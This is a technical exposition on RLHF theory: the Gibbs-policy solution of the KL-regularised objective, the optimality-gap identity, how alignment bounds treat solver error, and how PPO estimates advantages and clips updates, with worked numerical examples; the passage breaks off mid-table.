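# PPO as an approximate solver for KL-regularised alignment objectives, and how its accuracy compares with what theory assumes

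## The objective and its exact solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Usually, people compare responses to the same prompt, a second model learns from their choices to score any response, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. A penalty keeps the adjusted model close to the original. Most of the early work made these adjustments with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly samples a batch of responses and makes a few small updates.

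The objective is to maximise reward minus a KL penalty, and its exact solution can be written in one line. Nobody can compute that solution for a language model of practical size, so PPO searches for an approximation. Theorems about alignment usually assume that training reaches the exact solution, or one within a stated tolerance of it. How much this assumption matters depends on how far from the exact solution real training stops, a distance that can be defined precisely.

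### Policies and rewards

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole response, so for each prompt x the model defines a probability distribution over responses y. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy and written π(y | x). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) treated OpenAI's GPT-2 as a policy in this sense in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Much of the theory since then simplifies this by treating the whole response as a single action.

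The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training, which developers have usually already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions an alternative, which is to use an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning.

The quality of a response is harder to put into numbers. In early experiments Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful, so they asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations. Later work mostly uses pairs, and connects them to scores through the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

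P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

A response that scores one point above its rival therefore wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points above wins about 88%. The reward model is a neural network that outputs the score r. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula depends only on differences between scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding to the reward any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the solution of the optimisation problem.

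### The penalty

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

To estimate it, draw responses from π, note for each one the log of its probability under π minus the log of its probability under π_ref, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions coincide, and infinite when π produces something that π_ref never would. It is not symmetric, so the order of the arguments matters. The KL-regularised objective is

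J_β(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

with an average over prompts. The weight β is a price: how much reward one nat of divergence costs.

The main argument for the KL penalty is that developers train the reward model on responses from π_ref or something close to it. A policy that moves far from π_ref can produce responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Ziegler and colleagues gave this reason, and added that the penalty was also part of the task in their style experiments, where labellers judged how cheerful or descriptive a continuation was and the KL term had to keep it coherent and on topic. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give a reason that would hold even if the reward model were perfect. Expected reward alone is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring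 response, so a perfect optimiser would turn a varied text generator into one that produces only that response.

The penalty may do the first of these jobs badly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that it is too weak to keep a policy from overfitting to an inaccurate reward model. Some training recipes also omit it. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, reports that many recipes for reasoning models, which take their reward from an automatic check instead of a learned model, have no KL term, and neither do recent recipes for tool-using agents such as GLM-5 and Kimi K3. The solution below is undefined when β = 0, so what follows concerns training that keeps the penalty.

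### Deriving the Gibbs policy

Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. The vocabulary is finite and every system caps the length of a response, so the set of possible responses is finite, and a policy is just a list of non-negative numbers π(y) that sum to one. The task is to find the list that maximises

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

A Lagrange multiplier λ handles the requirement that the numbers sum to one. Add λ(Σ_y π(y) − 1) to the objective and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. The derivative of π log(π/π_ref) is log(π/π_ref) + 1, which gives one equation per response:

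r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y),

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(λ/β − 1).

The last factor is the same for every response. Since the probabilities have to sum to one, it must equal 1/Z, where

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

So the solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

This is the Gibbs policy, and Z is its partition function. The constraint that probabilities be non-negative holds automatically because an exponential is always positive. The maximum is unique because expected reward is linear in π and minus the KL divergence is strictly concave, which makes the whole objective strictly concave. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting responses to individual users, gives the same proof, but the result predates RLHF for language models, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work.

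π* multiplies the probability of each response under π_ref by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A large β puts all the multipliers near one, so π* hardly differs from π_ref. A small β puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring responses. If π_ref gives a response zero probability, π* does too, whatever the value of β.

### Why nobody can compute it

Each prompt has its own Z, which is a sum over all possible responses. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and, in their style tasks, continuations of 24 tokens. That makes 50,257²⁴ possible continuations, or nearly 10¹¹³ terms, and each term needs a probability from π_ref and a score from the reward model. Twenty-four tokens is very short by present standards. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) allows responses of up to 16,384 tokens, and with a vocabulary of the same size, the number of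 terms would have about 77,000 digits.

Z is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses from π_ref, so sampling can estimate it when β is not too small. An estimate of Z gives the probability of any given response under π*, but generating a response requires choosing one token at a time. The correct probability of the next token is its probability under π_ref multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over all continuations after that token, divided by the same average over all continuations from the present point. Each token therefore requires another sum of this kind. The same problem arises in *PoEM* (2026), a method for combining existing policies at generation time, whose target distribution has a similar form. Its decoder reweights every token separately, which in general only approximates the distribution over complete responses.

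PPO avoids computing the sum. Estimating J_β requires only samples from the current policy, their scores, and their probabilities under the current policy and the reference model, so PPO can try to raise J_β without first finding its maximum.

### The optimality gap

Any policy other than π* attains less than the best value of J_β. The optimality gap is the best attainable value minus the value attained, and for this objective it has an exact formula. Take logarithms in the definition of π* and solve for the reward:

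r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Now put this expression into J_β for an arbitrary policy π:

J_β(π) = E_{y∼π}{ β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] }.

The π_ref terms cancel, β log Z is a constant, and what remains inside the expectation is β times the log-ratio of π* to π. Hence

J_β(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it vanishes only between identical distributions. So β log Z is the highest value J_β can take, and only π* reaches it (a second proof of optimality, without derivatives). Subtracting,

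J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

The identity extends to many prompts by averaging both sides over them. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) and *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) both state it in full. Korbak and colleagues had written J_β as proportional to minus the divergence from π*, which leaves out the constant β log Z. The constant doesn't affect which policy maximises J_β, but it is needed to calculate how far a policy's J_β is from the maximum.

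This has a practical side. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the relation to justify reward minus KL penalty as a yardstick for training methods, since of two policies the one with the higher J_β is also the one nearer to π*, in this direction of the divergence. The comparison does not require Z. Saying how near either of them is does. (KL(π‖π*) is also easy to confuse with the KL(π‖π_ref) in the penalty, which anyone with both models can estimate from samples.)

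The identity is exact, but π* is the best of all distributions over responses, and the network may not be able to represent it. If it can't, part of the gap is approximation error that better training cannot remove. The identity also requires the reward r, the reference π_ref and β to stay fixed, because changing any of them changes π*. In practice they sometimes change. Ziegler and colleagues varied β during some runs to hold KL(π‖π_ref) at a chosen level. Zhang and Zhang periodically replace the reference with the current policy, and show that T such rounds, each solved exactly at weight β, produce the Gibbs policy for weight β/T and the original reference. A gap is therefore only meaningful together with the r, π_ref and β that define it. Since r is normally the learned reward, a gap of zero does not guarantee that people will like the responses.

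### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with π_ref = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), r = (0, 1, 2) and β = 0.5. The reference policy mostly gives the worst response and rarely the best.

The multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, e² ≈ 7.389 and e⁴ ≈ 54.598. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.700, 1.847 and 2.730, which sum to Z ≈ 5.277. Dividing by Z gives π* ≈ (0.133, 0.350, 0.517). The maximum of the objective is β log Z ≈ 0.5 × 1.663 ≈ 0.832.

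Suppose now that training stops at π = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The expected reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1. The divergence from the reference is

0.2 log(0.2/0.70) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.25) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.05) ≈ 0.552 nats,

so J_β ≈ 1 − 0.276 = 0.724, and the gap is 0.832 − 0.724 = 0.108. The identity should give the same number by another route:

KL(π‖π*) ≈ 0.2 log(0.2/0.133) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.350) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.517) ≈ 0.215 nats,

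and half of that is 0.108. The direction matters. KL(π*‖π) is about 0.249 nats, which would have given 0.124.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from π_ref (nats) | J_β | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.350 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.482 |
| Imperfect (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 1.000 | 0.552 | 0.724 | 0.108 |
| Always the third response (0, 0, 1) | 2.000 | 2.996 | 0.502 | 0.330 |
| Gibbs policy (0.133, 0.350, 0.517) | 1.385 | 1.106 | 0.832 | 0 |

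The policy that always gives the third response has the highest reward of the four, but it is further from the optimum than the imperfect policy because its penalty is almost 1.5. How far it is from the optimum depends on β. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy itself gives the third response more than 99.9% of the probability, while at β = 5 its probabilities are (0.648, 0.283, 0.069), not far from the reference.

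Zhang and Zhang observe that, at the optimum, the reward of a response minus its contribution to the penalty, β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], is the same for every response. Here that value is 0.832. For the imperfect policy (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the three values are 0.626, 0.562 and 1.307. The third is much higher than the others, so moving some probability to that response from either of them would raise J_β.

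### The problem as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret the Gibbs policy as a Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence, and Z normalises the product. In the example, the prior odds of the third response against the first are 1 to 14 and the evidence multiplies them by 54.6, so the posterior odds are 3.9 to 1.

They make the analogy exact by introducing a yes-or-no variable that records whether a response is "optimal", with exp(r/β) as the probability of yes. For that to be a probability, the reward must not exceed zero. Subtracting 2 from all three rewards in the example meets this condition without changing π*, and gives probabilities of 0.018, 0.135 and 1. The new Z, about 0.097, is the probability that a random response from the reference is optimal. J_β divided by β is a lower bound on the logarithm of Z, known as the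 evidence lower bound. Variational inference maximises this bound over the distributions one can represent. On this reading, RLHF with a KL penalty is variational inference, with a neural network defining the family of distributions.

Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that reinforcement learning is a poor formal framework for fine-tuning language models. Their distinction between defining a target distribution and approximating it is useful even to readers who reject that conclusion. Either step can fail on its own, since the target may misrepresent what people want or the trained policy may be far from a good target. They concede that their account does not yet explain some regularities of real training runs and offers little help with choosing hyperparameters. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the formal result probably does not cover runs that limit the divergence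 by stopping early instead of using an explicit penalty. Even where the result applies, it describes the limit of training and so only suggests what happens in practice.

That last reservation applies to everything derived above. A perfect solver would reach the Gibbs policy π*, but an actual run has a finite number of updates, noisy gradient estimates, and a network that may not be able to represent π*. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues compared policies from PPO with an estimate of the optimum on a small test problem and found a significant gap, which longer training largely closed. How closely does training approach π* in general?

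## How theory separates statistical error from computational error

Theorists who prove guarantees about alignment rarely try to establish how close a solver gets to the optimum. Those who allow for an imperfect solver write ε_opt for the largest optimality gap they will accept, and their final bound includes it alongside the terms that depend on data. The guarantee then holds only if the solver's gap is at most ε_opt, which has to be shown separately.

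### An algorithm with a stated tolerance

χ²-RLHF, an algorithm that Huang and colleagues analyse in an appendix, has its tolerance written into the last step:

1. Fit a reward model r̂ by maximum likelihood to n human comparisons, each between two responses from π_ref.
2. Take n_x further prompts, with no responses or labels attached. Define a regularised objective Ĵ(π) as the average over these prompts of the expected learned reward minus β times a penalty.
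3. Return a policy π̂, from a given class of policies, whose value of Ĵ is within ε_opt of the highest value in the class.

The penalty is not the KL divergence. Apart from a smoothing device, it is

C(π) = E_{y∼π}[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

which differs from the χ² divergence only by constants. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, whereas C averages the ratio itself, so C grows much faster when a policy favours responses that are rare under the reference. In the three-response example, the policy that always gives the response with reference probability 0.05 has a KL divergence of 3.0 nats and a C of 20. (For π_ref itself C is 1.) The smoothing adds a small multiple of π to the denominator, which caps the penalty. Without it, the guarantee would depend on the largest ratio that any policy in the class can produce.

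Huang and colleagues call step 3 "a purely computational problem" and name PPO as an algorithm for it. By that stage the reward model, the reference and the prompts are all known, so with unlimited computing time anyone could evaluate Ĵ for any policy as accurately as they liked. PPO estimates Ĵ from samples, so its estimates are noisy. The policy generates these samples and the reward model scores them, so reducing the noise takes computing time but no human labels. PPO's sampling noise therefore counts as computational error, even though it is statistical in the ordinary sense.

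The same reasoning explains why *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) classes PPO with a fixed reward model as an offline method. Although this method generates new text throughout training, it collects no new human feedback.

### The terms of the bound

Let V(π) be the expected true reward of a policy, with no penalty subtracted. Theorem B.1 in the appendix compares V(π̂) with V(π_c), where π_c is any comparator policy one would like to match. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, with R at least 1. Write C for the comparator's value C(π_c), N_r for the number of candidate reward functions and N_π for the number of candidate policies, and let L_r = log(N_r/δ) and L_π = log(N_π/δ). Then with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constant factors,

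V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≲ R e²ᴿ √(C L_r / n) + βC + R² e⁴ᴿ L_r / (βn) + R √(L_π / n_x) + ε_opt.

| Term | Source of the error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| R e²ᴿ √(C L_r / n) | The reward model misjudges the comparator's responses | More comparisons, or better coverage |
| βC | The penalty discourages moving to the comparator | A smaller β |
| R² e⁴ᴿ L_r / (βn) | The trained policy exploits mistakes in the reward model | More comparisons, or a larger β |
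| R √(L_π / n_x) | The policy does better on the sampled prompts than on others | More unlabelled prompts |
| ε_opt | The solver stops short of the maximum | More computation, or a better solver |

Here C also measures coverage. It is small when π_ref often produces the responses that π_c favours, in which case the reward model has been trained on many human comparisons of such responses. The bound depends only on the comparator's coverage, so poor coverage of other policies in the class does not weaken the guarantee.

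The exponential dependence on R comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, a response with a reward five points higher than its rival's wins 99.3% of comparisons, and one with a reward six points higher wins 99.8%, so telling the two cases apart takes many comparisons.

The bound has no term for approximation error because it relies on two realisability assumptions, which nobody can check for neural networks. These are that the candidate reward functions include the true reward, and that the policy class contains the best policy for the regularised objective with that reward.

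### Where ε_opt enters the proof

A simplified version of the proof shows why ε_opt is simply added. Suppose there are unlimited prompts and no smoothing, so that Ĵ(π) = E_π[r̂] − βC(π). Adding and subtracting Ĵ gives

V(π_c) − V(π̂) = [V(π_c) − Ĵ(π_c)] + [Ĵ(π_c) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket compares two policies on the same known objective, Ĵ. No policy in the class exceeds the maximum of Ĵ, and π̂ is within ε_opt of that maximum, so the bracket is at most ε_opt. The proof uses the solver only in this step. Huang and colleagues' detailed proof treats π̂ as an exact maximiser, so the bracket is at most zero and their detailed bound has no ε_opt term. Restoring the tolerance changes only the line that bounds this bracket.

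The other two brackets concern the reward model. Take two responses from π_ref and ask how far wrong r̂ is about the difference between their rewards. Let s be the root-mean-square size of this mistake, which shrinks as 1/√n. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average mistake on responses from some other policy π, measured relative to π_ref, is at most s√C(π). (The errors at π_ref itself cancel between the brackets.) Putting this in,

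V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ s√C(π_c) + βC(π_c) + ε_opt + [s√C(π̂) − βC(π̂)].

The last bracket is a quadratic in √C(π̂) with a negative leading coefficient, so it never exceeds s²/(4β), even though C(π̂) is unknown in advance and could be very large. Substituting this bound gives every term of the theorem except the one for prompts. The sum of these terms is smallest when β = s/(2√C(π_c)), which gives 2s√C(π_c) + ε_opt, but this choice requires knowing the comparator's coverage. Setting β = s avoids that requirement, but the leading term then grows with C(π_c) rather than √C(π_c).

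A KL penalty can grow too slowly to offset s√C(π̂), which is why the guarantee needs χ². The step that produces ε_opt only compares two values of the same objective, so it doesn't depend on the penalty. This additive tolerance is therefore the only part of Theorem B.1 that carries over to PPO on the KL-regularised objective.

### Reasons for keeping separate accounts

This way of dividing up error is older than RLHF. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet divided the excess error of a trained predictor into three parts. Approximation error arises because even the best predictor in the chosen class is imperfect. Estimation error arises because the predictor that best fits the sample is not the best in the class. Optimisation error arises because the algorithm stops before it finds the best fit. They argued that when data are plentiful and computing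 time is short, a crude optimiser that gets through more examples can produce a better predictor than a more precise optimiser would.

In RLHF the data and compute budgets are even more distinct, because a comparison takes a person's time and a PPO update does not. If the optimisation error ε_opt is the largest term, buying more comparisons is a poor use of money. If the reward model's error is the largest, running PPO for longer improves the policy's score on the wrong objective.

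Separating the two errors also lets one proof cover many solvers. The data-dependent terms hold for every policy in the class at once, so they hold for whichever one the solver returns, and replacing PPO with another method means revising only ε_opt. The solver still affects the actual statistical error, however. A PPO run that starts at π_ref and stops early can reach only a small part of the class, and the statistical error over that part may be much smaller than a bound that covers every policy.

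Theorists also set ε_opt to zero to isolate what the data would allow with unlimited computation. A matching lower bound would then show that no amount of computation could do better with those data, so any remaining gap in practice would come from failing to find the optimum. Huang and colleagues open with a similar question. They ask whether overoptimisation, in which a policy's true quality falls while its learned reward rises, happens because the comparisons contain too little information or because existing algorithms use them badly. The second possibility covers more than ε_opt, because an algorithm can also use data badly by maximising the wrong objective, which a perfect solver would not fix.

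### Three ways to treat the solver

Proofs deal with the solver's error in different ways. The simplest is to assume it away. Xiong and colleagues define a policy improvement oracle, which takes any reward function and returns the Gibbs policy exactly. They use it to prove their guarantees and only afterwards discuss approximating it with PPO or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Working out what the oracle leaves out takes one line. Let π̂ be the Gibbs policy for a learned reward r̂, and let J_β be the KL-regularised objective with that reward. By the identity for the optimality gap, a comparator satisfies

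J_β(π_c) − J_β(π̂) = −β·KL(π_c‖π̂),

which is never positive, and Xiong and colleagues keep it in their bounds as a small bonus. If the solver returns some other policy π̃, the difference becomes

J_β(π_c) − J_β(π̃) = −β·KL(π_c‖π̂) + β·KL(π̃‖π̂).

The extra term is the optimality gap of π̃. Depending on its size, it can cancel the bonus many times over.

An oracle of this kind is possible in principle. Rejection sampling draws responses from π_ref and keeps each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and the responses it keeps follow the Gibbs policy exactly. Xiong and colleagues calculate that for β = 0.1, when a typical response scores one point below the best, rejection sampling accepts about one response in 22,000. The obstacle is therefore computation, since closing the gap would take impractically many samples but no further labels. Xiong and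 colleagues propose sampling through a sequence of intermediate distributions, which raises the acceptance rate at each step above 36%, but every step needs samples from the previous distribution, and in practice those come from a trained model that only approximates it.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, start from an exact oracle and then remove it. They restrict themselves to finite sets of prompts and responses, rewards that are linear in d_R features, and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features up to normalisation. With exact optimisation, RLHF falls short of the best true reward by an amount of order √(d_R/n), and DPO by an amount of order d_P/(βn). Both also pay for the penalty, up to β times the KL divergence of the reward-maximising policy from the reference. If the two feature counts are equal, then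 ignoring constants and coverage the two rates cross at n = d/β². At β = 0.1 that is 100 comparisons per feature, with RLHF ahead below this point and DPO ahead above it. (DPO can also tune β to the sample size, which gives it the same 1/√n rate as RLHF.)

That comparison assumes that both methods reach their optima. When Nika and colleagues replace the oracle with gradient-based algorithms, new terms appear that shrink as the number of steps grows. RLHF has two of these terms, one for the policy and one for the reward model, because fitting the reward model is also an optimisation problem. Theorem B.1 has no term for the reward model's optimisation error. Its ε_opt covers only the policy step, and it assumes that the reward model is the exact maximum-likelihood fit.

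Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward outside the linear class. If the best linear reward is wrong by at most ε_app on every response, RLHF's bound increases by 2ε_app, and collecting more comparisons does not remove this term. They again assume exact optimisation here, so none of their bounds includes approximation, statistical and computational error together.

An explicit ε_opt is the most general of these treatments, since it covers any solver and any class of policies, including neural networks, but it is also the least informative. Nika and colleagues can relate their computational error to a number of steps because their policies are simple and they designed their update, a relative of the natural policy gradient, for the proof. Neither condition holds for PPO on a language model.

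### From a gap in value to a distance between policies

A tolerance on the objective can look stricter than it is. For the KL-regularised objective, a gap of ε means that KL(π‖π*) = ε/β, where π* is again the Gibbs policy. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses:

TV(π, π*) ≤ √(KL(π‖π*)/2) = √(ε/(2β)).

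For the imperfect policy in the three-response example, the gap of 0.108 at β = 0.5 gives a bound of 0.328. This is only slightly above the true distance of 0.317, which is the difference between the best response's probability under the Gibbs policy (0.517) and under the imperfect policy (0.2).

A given ε guarantees much less as β falls. With ε = 0.01, the total variation is at most 0.1 when β = 0.5, and at most 0.32 when β = 0.05. When β = 0.005 the bound is 1, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. A developer who lowers β to let the policy move further, but keeps the same tolerance, therefore accepts a much larger possible difference in behaviour. The χ² penalty has a similar dependence on β. Without smoothing, and with every distribution allowed as a policy, the distance to the optimum is at most ½√(ε/β).

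The divergence also adds up over tokens. Pinsker's bound becomes vacuous at two nats, which is an average of only 0.004 nats per token over a 500-token response. So two policies can be almost indistinguishable at each token and still differ a good deal in which complete responses they tend to give.

The direction of the divergence matters too. Suppose the Gibbs policy gives one kind of response 10% of the probability, and the trained policy never produces it but is otherwise correct. The divergence is −log 0.9, or about 0.105 nats, so at β = 0.05 the loss in value is only 0.005. If the trained policy instead gives 10% to a kind of response that should have a probability of 0.0001, the total variation is almost the same, but the divergence is nearly six times as large. A small loss in value is therefore better evidence that the policy avoids bad responses than that it has kept all the good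 ones.

Diversity is one property that depends on this. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) study the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. They prove that this probability differs between a model and its target by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. They study supervised fine-tuning and use the divergence in the other direction, but the inequality holds in both directions, so for a policy trained with a KL penalty the difference is at most √(ε/β). This bound can be very loose. In the three-response example it is 0.46, while the two probabilities are 0.44 and 0.41.

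Finally, ε is an average over prompts, so an ε of 0.01 could come from a gap of 1 on one prompt in a hundred and no gap on the rest.

### When the solver's error dominates

When β is tuned and there are enough unlabelled prompts to make their term negligible, the bound in Theorem B.1 has the form A/√n + ε_opt, where n is the number of comparisons. Only the first term, the statistical error, shrinks as n grows. The two terms are equal when n = (A/ε_opt)², and beyond that point further comparisons reduce the bound only slightly. If A were 10 and ε_opt were 0.05, the terms would be equal at 40,000 comparisons, with a total of 0.10. Collecting 120,000 more would reduce the total to 0.075, and no number of comparisons could bring it below 0.05.

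The solver's error, ε_opt, must therefore shrink at a rate of 1/√n to fall as fast as the statistical error. The tuned β shrinks at the same rate, so ε_opt/β stays constant, and so does the bound on the distance between the trained policy and its optimum. As n grows, the guarantee on reward improves, but the bound does not guarantee that the policy gets closer to that optimum.

The constants in this bound are far too large for working out how accurate a real solver needs to be. In the detailed version of the theorem, when R = 1, the coefficient of √(C log(3N_r/δ)/n) is about 209. Even in a very easy case, with perfect coverage, about 370 candidate reward functions and a 5% chance of failure, the statistical term alone exceeds 1, the whole range of the reward, until n passes 437,000. The summarisation dataset on which Huang and colleagues ran their experiments has 92,900 training comparisons,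 and a neural reward model has vastly more than 370 candidates. The form of the bound is still useful because it shows that more labels reduce some terms but not ε_opt. That term is a worst-case limit on the true reward lost through an imperfect solver, so the actual loss may be smaller.

Theorem B.1 also provides no estimate of ε_opt for PPO. Huang and colleagues assume that the last step reaches the stated accuracy and remark that people can use policy-gradient methods for it in practice. They don't say how many updates would be enough, and their experiments test a modified form of DPO rather than PPO. A developer can't read ε_opt off a training curve either, because the curve shows the value that the policy has reached but not the maximum.

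## How PPO optimises the objective

PPO raises J_β by repeatedly estimating the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's weights would increase J_β fastest, and updating the weights accordingly. The partition function Z does not appear in this gradient.

### The policy gradient

Write π_θ for the policy that a network with weights θ defines. For a single prompt, the objective is

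J_β(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) R_θ(y), where R_θ(y) = r(y) − β log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)].

R_θ(y) is the penalised reward of one response. The weights affect both factors, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇J_β = Σ_y R_θ(y) ∇π_θ(y) − β Σ_y π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y).

Since ∇log π_θ = ∇π_θ/π_θ, the second sum equals Σ_y ∇π_θ(y). This is the gradient of the total probability, which is always one, so the sum is zero. The same substitution turns the first sum into an average over the policy's own responses:

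∇J_β = E_{y∼π_θ}[R_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)].

To estimate it, draw responses from the current policy, multiply each one's penalised reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and average.

By the formula for the optimality gap, R_θ(y) also equals β log Z − β log[π_θ(y)/π*(y)]. The term β log Z is the same for every response, so it does not affect the average gradient, because a constant times ∇log π_θ averages to zero for the reason just given. Subtracting any number that does not depend on the sampled response also leaves the average gradient unchanged. Such a number is called a baseline, and a good one makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. The usual baseline is the policy's average penalised reward, and subtracting it from R_θ(y) gives the response's advantage.

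In the three-response example, the imperfect policy (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) has penalised rewards of 0.626, 0.562 and 1.307. Their average under the policy is 0.724, so the advantages are −0.098, −0.162 and 0.583. Suppose the network stores one adjustable number per response and converts them to probabilities with a softmax. The gradient for each number is then the response's probability times its advantage, which gives −0.020, −0.097 and 0.117. A step of size 1 along this gradient changes the policy to (0.203, 0.564, 0.233) and raises J_β to 0.747, which closes about a fifth of the gap.

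That step used all three responses, whereas PPO uses only those it samples. A sample of four has a 41% chance of missing the best response, in which case the estimate contains no direct evidence in that response's favour.

### Rewards for single tokens

PPO usually treats each token as a separate action a_t, chosen in a state s_t that consists of the prompt and the tokens so far. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty splits in the same way. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF*, write the result as a list with one reward per token:

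u_t = −β log[π(a_t | s_t)/π_ref(a_t | s_t)], with the score r(x, y) added at the last token.

These rewards add up to the penalised reward of the whole response. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, note that the token-level and whole-response problems are equivalent as long as later rewards count as much as earlier ones. In reinforcement learning terms, this means a discount factor γ of 1. (The log-ratio of the sampled token is only one way to estimate the divergence, and the choice of estimator can change the objective.)

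Working with tokens makes it possible to give each token its own advantage. A token cannot affect rewards that came before it, so its advantage should depend only on the rewards from that point on. It should also allow for how promising the response already looked. PPO uses a critic for this, a network V(s_t) that predicts the total reward still to come. The critic's one-step error is

δ_t = u_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

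with V set to zero once the response has ended. A positive δ_t means that things went better at this token than the critic had predicted.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method of Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds up the current and later errors with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

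At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the current error. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward received from this token onwards minus V(s_t). This estimate is correct on average however inaccurate the critic is, but it is noisy because it includes the randomness of every later token.

Suppose a response has three tokens, β = 0.1, log-ratios of 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0, and a score of 1. With the critic's predictions in the third column, the advantages are:

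| Token | Reward u_t | V(s_t) | Â at λ = 0 | Â at λ = 0.95 | Â at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.435 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.60 | −0.08 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Last | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The second token has a negative advantage at λ = 0 because the critic's prediction fell from 0.60 to 0.50 after it. At λ = 0.95 its advantage is positive because the full response scored well. Whether training makes this token more or less likely therefore depends on λ and on how accurate the critic's lower prediction was.

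The critic matters even more for long responses. With λ = 0.95, the weight on an error 500 tokens later is about 7 × 10⁻¹², so the final score affects early tokens almost entirely through the critic's predictions. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues explain that λ below 1 biases the gradient only when the critic is inaccurate, whereas γ below 1 biases it even with a perfect critic. They consider bias more serious than noise because more samples reduce noise, but a biased method can settle on a policy that isn't even a local optimum, no matter how many samples it has. Extra computation therefore may not remove the part of ε_opt that comes from an inaccurate critic.

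### The clipped surrogate

Generating responses is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that produced the responses. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio

ρ_t = π_θ(a_t | s_t)/π_old(a_t | s_t),

where π_old is the policy that generated the batch. Averaging ρ_t Â_t over the batch gives a surrogate objective, and its gradient at π_θ = π_old is the policy gradient. Further away, the correction is incomplete because π_old also chose the earlier tokens that make up each state, and the advantages describe π_old and not the new policy. Maximising the surrogate without restriction would exploit these errors.

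Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore replace ρ_t Â_t with

min{ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε_clip, 1 + ε_clip) Â_t},

where clip moves any value outside the interval to the nearer end. The width ε_clip, often 0.2, has nothing to do with the tolerance ε_opt. With ε_clip = 0.2 and advantages of 2 and −2, the rule works as follows:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Effect on the token |
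|---|---|---|---|---|---|
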